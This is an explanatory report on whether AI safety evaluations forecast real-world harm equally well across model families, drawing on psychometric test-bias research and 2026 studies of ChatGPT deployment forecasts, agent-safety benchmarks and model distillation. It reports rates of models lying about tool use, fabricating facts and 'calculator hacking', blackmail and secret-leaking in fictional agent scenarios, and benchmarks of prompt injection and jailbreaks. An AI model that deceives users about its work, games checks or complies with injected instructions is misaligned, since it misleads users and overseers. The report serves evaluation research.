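# Do safety evaluations predict equally well across AI model families and architectures?

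## The question and the terms it needs

A safety evaluation is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the responses, that developers and regulators use to judge how risky an artificial intelligence (AI) model is. They use the score to forecast how the model will behave after release, such as how often it will produce violent material or deceive a user about its own work. The forecast depends on the link between test scores and later behaviour, which has to be estimated from models already in use. In practice, a developer estimates this link from its own models, because it can see their traffic. The link may or may not hold for other developers' models. Psychologists who study tests of people have worked on the same problem since the 1960s and call it differential prediction.

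OpenAI's models supply a worked case. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two figures for each of several ChatGPT models. One was the model's failure rate on "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that had drawn bad responses before. The other was the rate at which the released model produced the same kind of content in ordinary use. For violent content, GPT-5 failed on 9.1% of the prompts and produced such content in 7.7 of every 100,000 turns of real conversation. The figures for GPT-5.1 were 14.5% and 11.3, and for GPT-5.2 they were 9.1% and 11.4. For each kind of harm the team fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the three pairs,

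$$\log(\text{real-use rate}) = \alpha \cdot \log(\text{test rate}) + \beta,$$

and used it, as a baseline for another forecasting method, to convert the next model's test rate into a forecast. On the rounded figures for violence, α comes to about 0.4, and GPT-5.4's failure rate of 16.9% converts to roughly 12 per 100,000. The real rate turned out to be 13.7.

Now suppose that an outsider, such as a regulator or an insurer, runs the same prompts on a rival developer's model, which also fails on 16.9% of them. The outsider cannot see the rival's traffic, so he uses OpenAI's line to estimate a rate of 12 per 100,000. That estimate may be right, but the line includes no data from rival models, and the prompts come from conversations in which earlier models on OpenAI's service went wrong. A model with different weaknesses could do well on those prompts and badly elsewhere, or the reverse, so its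 real rate could as easily be 4 or 40 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues raise a similar doubt about WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They also made forecasts from WildChat, but could not tell whether it predicts the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of other laboratories' models.

### Scores, outcomes and families

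An item is a single prompt or task in an evaluation, and the score summarises a model's responses to all the items. The outcome, which psychologists call the criterion, is whatever people want the score to predict, here the rate of violent content in real use. The prediction line is the fitted relation used to predict the outcome from the score. The reference family is the GPT-5 series, on which OpenAI's researchers estimated their prediction line. An evaluation's predictive validity is how closely its scores track outcomes.

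A safety evaluation scores a model on particular items, but a claim that the model is safe covers much more than those items. *Validity*, a chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measuring AI, gives the hypothetical example of a coding test whose items come from a popular tutorial website. Scores are stable from one run to the next, and the test passes every internal check. However, the top-scoring models are the ones whose training data included the website, so the test has measured memory rather than skill. Because this error raises the scores of only those models, the same test can be a good guide to the skill of some models and a poor guide to that of others.

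A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage of data, code or weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). Architecture means the design of the network and the way it produces text. Most chat models write one word or word fragment after another, while a diffusion model drafts a whole passage and then refines it in several steps. The training recipe is the data and methods used to train a model, including how the developer taught it to refuse. Family, architecture and recipe often change together, but not always. Two developers can build nearly identical networks and teach them to refuse in quite different ways, and one developer can change its recipe between two releases of the same family. When a forecast fails for a rival's model, it matters which of these differences is responsible, because the forecast will also fail for other models with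 that difference.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say a test "does not work" for a model family may mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the other two. The family may score worse than others. Its scores may track outcomes less closely than in other families, which is differential validity. Or a prediction line shared across families may consistently predict outcomes that are too high or too low for that family, which is predictive bias.

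Some evaluations report the share of safe responses and others the share of unsafe ones, so this report restates every score as predicted risk to make them comparable. The error is the real rate minus the forecast. A positive error is called under-prediction, because the model is more dangerous than forecast, and a negative error is called over-prediction. Over-prediction can keep a useful and harmless model off the market, but under-prediction is the error that lets harm occur without warning.

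The invented figures below cover three releases from each of four families, with rates per 100,000 conversations. The prediction line comes from the reference family.

| Family | Forecasts | Real rates | Average forecast | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10, 20, 30 | 12, 16, 32 | 20 | 0.94 | 0 |
| B: scores worse | 30, 40, 50 | 32, 36, 52 | 40 | 0.94 | 0 |
| C: differential validity | 10, 20, 30 | 16, 8, 36 | 20 | 0.69 | 0 |
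| D: predictive bias | 10, 20, 30 | 22, 26, 42 | 20 | 0.94 | +10 |

The test correctly identifies family B as twice as risky as the reference family. In family C the errors cancel out on average, but a single forecast can miss by 12. Family D is the troubling one because every model in it is worse than forecast, even though its forecasts are identical to the reference family's and its correlation is just as high. A developer who published only that correlation would appear to have an excellent test.

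An average error of zero doesn't prove that a line predicts well for a family either. The line can run too low for the family's riskiest models and too high for its safest, and these errors cancel out in the average. Detecting them requires comparing whole lines, as the testing profession does with its regression methods.

Public debate focuses mostly on gaps in scores. In *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2025), the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American association of testing specialists, argues that gaps between racial and ethnic groups reflect real inequalities in wealth and schooling and do not prove a test biased. It compares faulting the test for them to blaming a thermometer for global warming. Likewise, developers need evidence from outcomes, not just their models' ranking, to tell whether a safety evaluation is rigged or sound.

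### Where the question comes from

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination in American employment and in programmes with federal funding, and tests for jobs and college places soon came under suspicion. *Test fairness* (Camilli, 2006) describes how the law developed. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), a challenger could attack a hiring practice for its effects, whether or not the employer had intended them. The usual threshold was a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The employer could still defend the practice with evidence that it was job-related. Employers and colleges therefore needed to know whether their tests predicted equally well for every group.

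Later work built on a definition of test bias from T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at Educational Testing Service, which produced the college admission test then called the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT). She presented it in a research bulletin (Cleary, 1966) and a journal article (Cleary, 1968), both titled *Test Bias*. Under her definition, a test is biased for members of a subgroup if it produces "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for them on the criterion it was designed to predict. This means that the line fitted to everyone together is consistently too high or too low for that group. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) points out that the definition concerns predictions, not differences in average scores. Cleary distinguished this kind of bias from item bias, which *An Investigation of Item Bias PSAT* (Cleary and Hilton, 1966) had examined. An item, or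 single question, is biased if a group does unexpectedly well or badly on it. That idea grew into the study of differential item functioning.

Cleary applied her definition to Black and White students at three racially integrated colleges, with college grades as the criterion. At two colleges in the east, she found no significant difference between the groups' lines. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed, and the common line over-predicted the grades of Black students, the opposite of what many people had expected. Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, extended the comparison to 13 institutions and looked in particular for cases where a line suited to White students would under-predict for Black students. This is almost exactly the worry about applying OpenAI's line to a rival.

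Cleary's bulletin also shows why correlations are a poor guide to whether a test predicts equally well across groups. It describes an analysis of Georgia's state colleges in which the raw correlations between test scores and first-year grades were higher for White women than for Black women. After the analysts corrected for the narrower spread of scores at the Black colleges, the correlations were higher for Black students. A narrow spread lowers a correlation even when the underlying relation is the same. Model families are prone to this problem because a developer's successive releases may all score within a few points of one another.

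Sixty years of research have not settled whether tests predict equally well for different groups of people. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, by Aguinis and Culpepper, reports that most of the older studies found that tests slightly over-predicted the performance of Black students. In 2010 Aguinis and other colleagues used simulations to argue that the standard statistical procedure tends to miss differences in slope and to find differences in level that may not exist. A later comparison of 29,734 Black and 304,372 White students found that the bias varied from college to college, even after corrections for sample size and similar artefacts. For Hispanic job applicants, two research groups reached opposite conclusions about the direction of the error, largely because they disagreed about which statistical corrections to apply. If predictive bias varies between colleges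 for the same test and the same groups, an evaluation that predicts the behaviour of a rival's chatbot well may still misjudge the same rival's coding agent.

The profession nevertheless agreed on what to look for. NCME, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the American Psychological Association (APA) have issued joint standards since 1966, and their *History of the Standards* lists later editions from 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014. According to Camilli, the 1999 edition was the first with a chapter on fairness. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines predictive bias as a difference between groups in the pattern of association between test scores and other variables. An analyst can look for it by comparing the groups' slopes and intercepts or by checking for systematic deviations from a common line. The 2014 edition is still current,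 but in June 2024 the three bodies named a committee to revise it, as AERA announced in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024).

### From people to models

Cleary's definition applies almost unchanged when models replace students, a safety evaluation replaces the SAT, and a rate of harmful behaviour replaces grades. The main difference is who is harmed by the error. Cleary thought "unfair" fitted best when the prediction was too low, because a student with an under-predicted grade might lose a college place she had earned. When a forecast of a model's risk is too low, the developer benefits and the users are harmed.

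Much of the old dispute over fairness is also irrelevant to model families. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that Robert Thorndike, a psychologist, objected in 1971 that a shared prediction line does not make selection fair. He proposed that each group's share of places should match its share of the people who would succeed. Richard Darlington then showed that the two criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ on the outcome. By the end of the decade researchers had largely stopped looking for an agreed criterion, because the choice depended on what one thought society owed to disadvantaged groups. That question does not arise for model families, which are not owed a share of approvals. A developer can reasonably object to over-prediction that keeps its product off the market, but that is a complaint about accuracy, which Cleary's definition already covers.

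The statistics are harder to apply to AI, mostly because there are so few models. The studies of college admission drew on hundreds of thousands of students, while each of OpenAI's lines has three points. Cleary had a milder version of this problem when staff at several colleges overestimated how many Black students they had, and a count at some of those colleges found too few to analyse. She could try another college, but a regulator who wants a fourth release from a model family has to wait for the developer to build it.

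Those few models are also related, since successive models in a family share data, code or weights. A quirk that makes the forecast wrong for one will probably make it wrong for the next, whereas whatever makes one student do better than predicted usually has no bearing on another student with the same score. Three errors in the same direction within a family may therefore have a single cause, which makes it hard to show that an error is "consistent" in Cleary's sense.

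Developers also revise a model's standing instructions and other settings while it is in service. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, rates varied more during one model's period of service than from one model to the next, although these changes make the comparison hard to interpret. An outcome therefore describes a particular version over particular weeks, and a prediction line that ignores the dates mixes outcomes from different versions and periods.

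In other respects, models are much easier to study than people. Robert Guion, who wrote on employment testing in 1966, defined unfair discrimination in terms of each applicant's probability of success on the job, but noted that an employer can see only whether a person succeeds, not the probability. Researchers can give a model the same prompt a thousand times and count how often it responds in a given way. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Samples that large measure each model's rate quite precisely, except for very rare harms. But more conversations don't add more models, so a prediction line fitted across models can still be uncertain even when each point is precise.

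As Stanford AIMS Lab notes, researchers can also change a model's training data, objectives or fine-tuning to find out whether the property a test is meant to measure actually produces the score. To study prediction, they can retrain a copy of the model with one of these changed and check whether the score and the outcome move together. An admissions office can't do this, because it can't send the same student through a different school and test her again. Outsiders can run such experiments on models whose weights are public, but for other models they depend on the developer.

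## Choosing the outcome, the groups and the number of models

To find out whether a safety evaluation predicts equally well across model families, an analyst has to choose an outcome, sort the models into groups and determine how many of them are independent. A bad choice can make families appear to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference, and better statistics later will not correct the error.

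### The outcome

The most direct outcome is the rate of a harm in real traffic, which Williams and colleagues used for OpenAI's models. Usually only the developer can measure it, and the events are rare. If a harm occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns, a sample of 100,000 turns will contain about 10 cases, and chance typically moves that count up or down by three. If a harm occurs once in 100 million turns, about 99 of every 100 samples of a million turns will contain no cases.

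Even when measured exactly, failure rates can differ between two developers because their users send different requests. Suppose that two models behave identically, and each gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests and to no other requests. Dangerous requests make up one in 1,000 on the first developer's service and one in 10,000 on the second's, so the real rates are 1 and 0.1 harmful answers per 100,000 requests. A prediction line based on the first developer's data would over-predict tenfold for the second, solely because the users differ. The two developers could fix this by measuring the failure rate for each kind of request and averaging the rates with the same weights. They would have to sort their traffic in the same way and share the results.

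How a model is used can matter more than which family it belongs to. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), researchers tested 34 models under six conditions, such as answering from memory or with clean evidence supplied. The condition accounted for 45% of the variance in high-risk errors, and model family for 8%. Differences in how families responded to the conditions accounted for another 4%. This small share is mildly reassuring because it means changing the condition affected most families similarly. But the researchers chose the six conditions, and two developers' real products may differ more than the study suggests.

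Outsiders rarely see data from real use. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks (published evaluations). Those in industry described judging products by internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback, rather than by benchmarks. Companies rarely share their internal evaluations. One interviewee had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any model developer had adopted it. People who build public tests therefore have few outcomes to check their results against.

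The interviewees also questioned whether results would hold outside the test, which is known as external validity. Harms change, as with a recent wave of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, and prompts leak into training data. One interviewee thought a prompt was valid only until he shared it, and he gave each dataset an expiry date. He was the only one of the five who regularly updated his benchmark. A model family that has trained on leaked prompts will look safer than it is, and the forecast of its harm will be too low.

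Another interviewee, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Two developers who label their own traffic may therefore count different things as harm. Interviews with five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't show how common these problems are, but each problem is enough to invalidate a comparison.

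Anyone can count disclosed incidents, but the count depends on how much people use a model, how many incidents come to light and how many the developer publishes. Suppose one developer's model has a billion conversations, with one serious incident in every 10 million, and the developer publishes half of the incidents. It reports 50. A second developer's model has 100 million conversations, with five serious incidents in every 10 million, but the developer publishes only a tenth of them. It reports five, although its model has five times as many serious incidents per conversation. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) mentions the Hugging Face hack of 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity. An analyst could count that as one incident or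 as hundreds.

In a public red-teaming contest, outsiders compete to make models misbehave, so failures are common. The results measure how well a model withstands determined attack, which may have little to do with how often it fails in ordinary use. Contestants may also put more effort into attacking a famous model, so the analyst needs the success rate per attempt and, ideally, results from the same attacks on every model.

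A human-uplift trial randomly assigns people to attempt a task with or without a model's help, and compares how well the two groups do. For deliberate misuse, this comes closest to measuring what the model adds. But a trial needs many participants to produce one result per model, so there will seldom be enough results to fit a line. If two developers run separate trials, a difference between their results may come from the participants or the task rather than the models.

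The remaining option is a held-out behavioural test, one that played no part in the score. An analyst can give the same tasks to every accessible model, but tests vary in how closely they match real behaviour. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's answer about a described scenario is a poor guide to what an agent built on that model would do, because the agent receives far messier information, can take many more actions, sees the results of its actions and processes all this differently. They concede that the evidence is preliminary. They also point out that harm depends on what follows from a model's output, so even a perfect record of outputs would not fully measure it.

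With agents, the analyst also has to decide whether to test the model alone or together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. *Data*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, treats the two as one unit because the scaffold contributes substantially to performance. If the score comes from a bare model and the outcome from a finished product, a forecast can fail for one family because its developer built a different scaffold.

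| Outcome | Who can see it | How common the events are | Main obstacle to comparing developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in real traffic | Usually only the developer | Rare | Different users and products |
| Disclosed incidents | Everyone | Very rare | Different amounts of use and disclosure |
| Red-teaming contest | The organisers, and others if they publish | Common | Uneven effort by contestants |
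| Human-uplift trial | Whoever runs it | One result per model | Different participants and tasks |
| Held-out behavioural test | Anyone with access to the models | Common | Uncertain link to real use |

Held-out tests in which agents take actions are the most practical outcome for an outsider comparing model families, since they control the tasks and the grading. The outsider would still want real traffic from at least a few developers, to check that the held-out test is worth predicting.

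### The groups

Grouping models by developer suits regulators, because they regulate developers. But developers differ in several ways at once, as these five invented models illustrate.

| Model | Developer | Architecture | Recipe | Weights | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Word by word | P1 | Closed | 2025 |
| 2 | P | Word by word | P2 | Closed | 2026 |
| 3 | Q | Word by word | Q1 | Open | 2025 |
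| 4 | Q | Diffusion | Q1 | Open | 2026 |
| 5 | R | Word by word | R1, applied to model 3 | Open | 2026 |

Suppose that a prediction line fitted to P's models under-predicts for Q's. Models 1 and 3 share an architecture and a release year, but differ in developer, recipe and weights. If these effects simply add up, the gap between the two forecast errors is

$$e_3 - e_1 = (\text{Q} - \text{P}) + (\text{Q1} - \text{P1}) + (\text{open} - \text{closed}),$$

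which is one measurement and three unknowns. The other pairs are no better. Models 1 and 2 differ in recipe and date, models 3 and 4 in architecture and date, and models 3 and 5 in developer, recipe and date. Testing more models of the same five types would make the gap more precise without explaining it. The analyst needs models that break the pattern, such as an open model from P with the same recipe as its closed one.

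Groups in real comparisons also differ in several ways at once. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median violation rate of 23.7% for 26 closed models and 72.8% for 46 open ones. This gap alone doesn't show that closed weights make a model safer. One closed model, an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a violation rate of 93.3%, as bad as the worst open models. The researchers attributed this to its age, and they examined size and release date as further possible causes of the gap.

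Researchers can separate the effects of company and architecture when enough models share one but not the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many companies on the leaderboard use the same architecture, so a regression could estimate both effects. Sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Developers make most open models from other open models, so part of the architecture effect may come from shared weights.

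Researchers who train the models themselves can better separate the causes of differences in safety results. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) divides this variation among the data recipe, the base model and the random seed of post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around those refusals. Pairs of "twin" models had more similar results than pairs that shared only a recipe. Two models from the same run were also more alike than two from separate runs, even when the researchers had given them different safety data. A model's recipe alone is therefore not enough to place it in a group.

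An analyst should fix the groups before seeing the forecast errors, and record every column of the table for every model. The analyst can then report a difference between developers without claiming to know its cause. That may be enough for a regulator who only wants to know whether to trust today's forecast for developer Q, but it won't show what to expect when Q changes its recipe.

### The count

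Since related models tend to share forecast errors, a plain count of models overstates the evidence. The overstatement is easy to calculate when all families are the same size. If *n* models fall into families of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two models in a family, then the models carry as much information about the average error as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

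independent models. Take 20 models in five families of four, with ρ at 0.5. They are worth eight independent models. If every family doubles in size, the 40 models are worth only about nine. If the analyst instead adds five new families of four, the 40 models are worth 16. New families are therefore far more valuable than new releases from old ones.

This assumes that the families are independent of one another, which is doubtful. Estimating the correlation between forecast errors directly would take outcomes from many models, so the available evidence is mostly indirect and concerns whether models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. On a second leaderboard, run by Stanford, Kim and colleagues found that two models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they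 came from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to counter this trend.

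In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were also correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate how similar the models are, because a surprising event makes any sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Errors that all families share shift every family equally, so they do not bias a test against any one of them. The greater danger is that an analyst counts two families as separate pieces of evidence when they share errors that the other families do not. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can cause such shared errors. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. According to the agencies, DeepSeek's sources included versions of Claude,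 GPT, Gemini and Grok, so its models would derive partly from those of four other companies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to three of these developers more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. If so, a distilled model could have much of the original's skill and style but refuse far fewer requests. An analyst could not treat it as an independent case or assume that the original's prediction line fits it.

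In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of distillation in how agents use tools. They gave 18 models from eight providers customer-service tasks and separated required steps from optional ones. To cancel a flight, for instance, every agent must call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the booking first. Pairs of models from the same family were 5.9 percentage points more similar in their tool habits than pairs from different families. The exception was a version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of optional tool choices, compared with 81.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1. Kimi-K2 was also slightly closer to Sonnet 4.5 than Opus 4.1 was in how it reused the results of earlier steps, but not in the order of its steps.

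Similar habits do not prove distillation, so Yang and colleagues distilled a model themselves and found that its tool habits became more like its teacher's and less like another model's. The agencies' account fits only loosely with the finding on Kimi-K2. They name GPT-4o as a source for that model, and they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models Moonshot distilled without saying which Moonshot model it was used for. Whatever the cause of the similarity, Kimi-K2 and Claude are probably not independent enough to count as two families.

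Researchers can also trace an open model's descent from its weights. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the angle between the layers of two models, which is zero for an exact copy and close to a right angle, or 1.571 radians, for unrelated models. An earlier benchmark of related models listed a Nemotron model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, apparently by mistake, since the angle between them was 1.567 and the Nemotron model's own documentation named a different parent. But the method also misses real relations. Llama-3.2-1B's developer made it by cutting down Llama-3.1-8B and then distilling at length, yet the angle between the two models was 1.565.

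Grouping models by descent can also produce different groups from grouping them by behaviour. Ritch found that a method based on outputs placed unrelated models from the same laboratory closer together than models from different laboratories, because they behaved alike. Forecast errors concern behaviour, so similar behaviour probably matters more here than shared descent.

Tieman and Markou go further and argue that the number of providers or families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. They collected responses from 38 models to the same prompts and measured the similarity of each pair by how much better the two models' texts compress together than separately, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs with less similar texts gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of exam questions, with an average correlation of −0.22. The Vendi score converts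 such similarities into an effective number of models, so five copies of one model count as one and five entirely different models count as five. An analyst could report that number beside the plain count. The correlation is modest, though, and models that fail the same exam questions may not cause the same harms.

Linguists have the same difficulty, since related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that gives each language one component shared with its family and another of its own. In one example, the placement of affixes and the placement of adpositions (words like "in" or "after") were clearly correlated across families. Within families the estimated correlation was 0.50, but the plausible range, from −0.67 to 0.98, was too wide to establish even whether it was positive or negative. Similarly, a safety evaluation's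 scores might separate careful developers from careless ones without showing which of one developer's releases is the most dangerous.

### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

An audit by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Safety, or Just Capability?*, shows how much these choices can change a result. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine organisations. Six of the models came from OpenAI, and three organisations had only one model each. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' past actions as safe or unsafe. In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, an agent reads material containing hidden malicious instructions, and in AgentHarm, it is asked to carry out harmful tasks. Eighteen models from eight organisations completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but AgentDojo covered only five models.

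In the first seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between recognising safe records on R-Judge and avoiding harmful tasks on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. (A rank correlation is +1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.) With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative. The 18-model result also depended on which organisations were included, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when one organisation was left out at a time.

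The instability came from having too few models, and especially too few developers, and more test items would not have helped much. When Wang and colleagues split the items of each of these three benchmarks into random halves, both halves gave almost the same ranking of the models.

Some of the scores were also hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score for recognising safe records. AgentHarm treats a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak agent can look cautious. On InjecAgent, the same model gave usable output on only 116 of 300 items. Its safety score was 32% on those items, but would be 12% of all 300 if every unusable output counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

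Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with three held-out outcomes. The first was success on 40 ordinary customer-service tasks. The second was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third was how safely it responded to 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three different jailbreaks. Since a capable model may do better on many tests, they first removed whatever each model's rank on two knowledge exams could explain, then correlated what was left. Higher values mean better or safer behavior on every measure.

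| Measure | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, recognising safe records | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Of the nine adjusted correlations, only the one between AgentHarm and jailbreaks can be distinguished from chance. It is also the least surprising, because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests and both use OpenAI models as graders. The correlation between R-Judge and blackmail falls from +0.37 to +0.04 when the score also gives credit for recognising unsafe records.

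The weak results do not show that the benchmarks fail to predict these outcomes. A standard approximation gives the smallest correlation that a study of *n* independent models has an 80% chance of detecting:

$$r_{\min} \approx \tanh\!\left(\frac{2.8}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

With 18 models, the smallest detectable correlation is 0.62, the same figure that Wang and colleagues report. If the 18 provided only as much information as eight independent models, it would be 0.85. Detecting a correlation of 0.3, which could still be useful to a regulator, would take about 85 independent models.

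To allow for related models, Wang and colleagues resampled by developer. The 19 models with both AgentHarm and jailbreak results came from eight developers. In each round, they drew eight developers at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. Each time a developer was drawn, they included all of its models. They recalculated the correlation for each round and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Any one developer is missing from about a third of the rounds, so a correlation that depends on a single developer's models will vary widely between rounds.

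For AgentHarm and jailbreaks, the interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97, so the association remained positive but could be anything from slight to almost perfect. Resampling individual models instead of developers would have treated six OpenAI models as six unrelated cases. The choice made a difference when Wang and colleagues compared how closely AgentHarm tracks jailbreaks and blackmail. The association with jailbreaks was stronger by 0.59, and the interval for this gap started at 0.07 when they resampled models but at zero when they resampled developers. With eight developers, even these intervals are rough, and Wang and colleagues present them as descriptions, not formal tests.

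Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, which adds further doubt. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation with jailbreaks would fall to +0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to +0.90.

Wang and colleagues later extended the capability comparison to 41 models from 12 organisations. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, a change small enough to be due to chance. The pattern also differed by developer. Among OpenAI's eight models, the more capable ones were generally safer in the blackmail scenarios, with a correlation of +0.59. Among Mistral's four, each more capable model was less safe. If these differences are real, predicting blackmail from capability would require a different slope for each developer. But four models would fall into that exact order by chance once in 24 times, and Wang and colleagues looked at six developers,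 which made it more likely that at least one would show such a pattern by chance.

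## Forecasts checked against one developer's real traffic

Wang and colleagues had no data from real use, so they could only compare one kind of test with another. OpenAI can see its own traffic, and in 2026 its researchers published forecasts of how often several models would misbehave in ChatGPT, next to the rates they measured after release. The results show how accurate such forecasts are under favourable conditions, when the forecaster knows the users, the product and the earlier models. Because all the models come from one developer, the results can't show whether forecasts would be as accurate for other developers' models.

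### Replaying old conversations

The method that Williams and colleagues set out to test, deployment simulation, needs no prediction line because it estimates the rate directly from ordinary conversations. For GPT-5.4 it had four steps:

1. The team drew a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, the previous model, and kept each conversation up to and including that message.
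2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply, in place of the one GPT-5.2 had given.
3. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or graphic violence. Most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.
4. After GPT-5.4's release, the same grader applied the same instructions to its real replies.

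The share of bad replies in step 3 is the forecast, and the share in step 4 is the outcome. The sample has the same mix of requests as ordinary use, so the two shares can be compared directly. The replayed conversations also look real. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations as tests, and about the same share of replayed ones, compared with nearly all conventional evaluations.

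The method replaces only one reply, so it misses any change in how users respond to the new model over a longer conversation. Replaying several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. The team also excluded some traffic, including business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results cover ordinary chat much better than professional or agentic use.

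### How close the forecasts came

Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be about 7 or 15.

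The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcomes. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and they tend to stay that way from one model to the next. On the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates without any testing.

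Eight of the 20 categories show how the forecasts for GPT-5.4 compared, in cases per 100,000 replies. The challenging prompts cover only disallowed content.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast from challenging prompts | Forecast from simulation | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
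| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases they later counted. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). Its largest gain was in the category for lying about tools, where it correctly forecast a steep rise. It lost about as much on fabricated facts, where it forecast that the rate would halve, but the rate rose.

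The researchers point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier categories. Some of this contrast is built in, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category in the first group. It is also impossible to know before release which categories will change that much.

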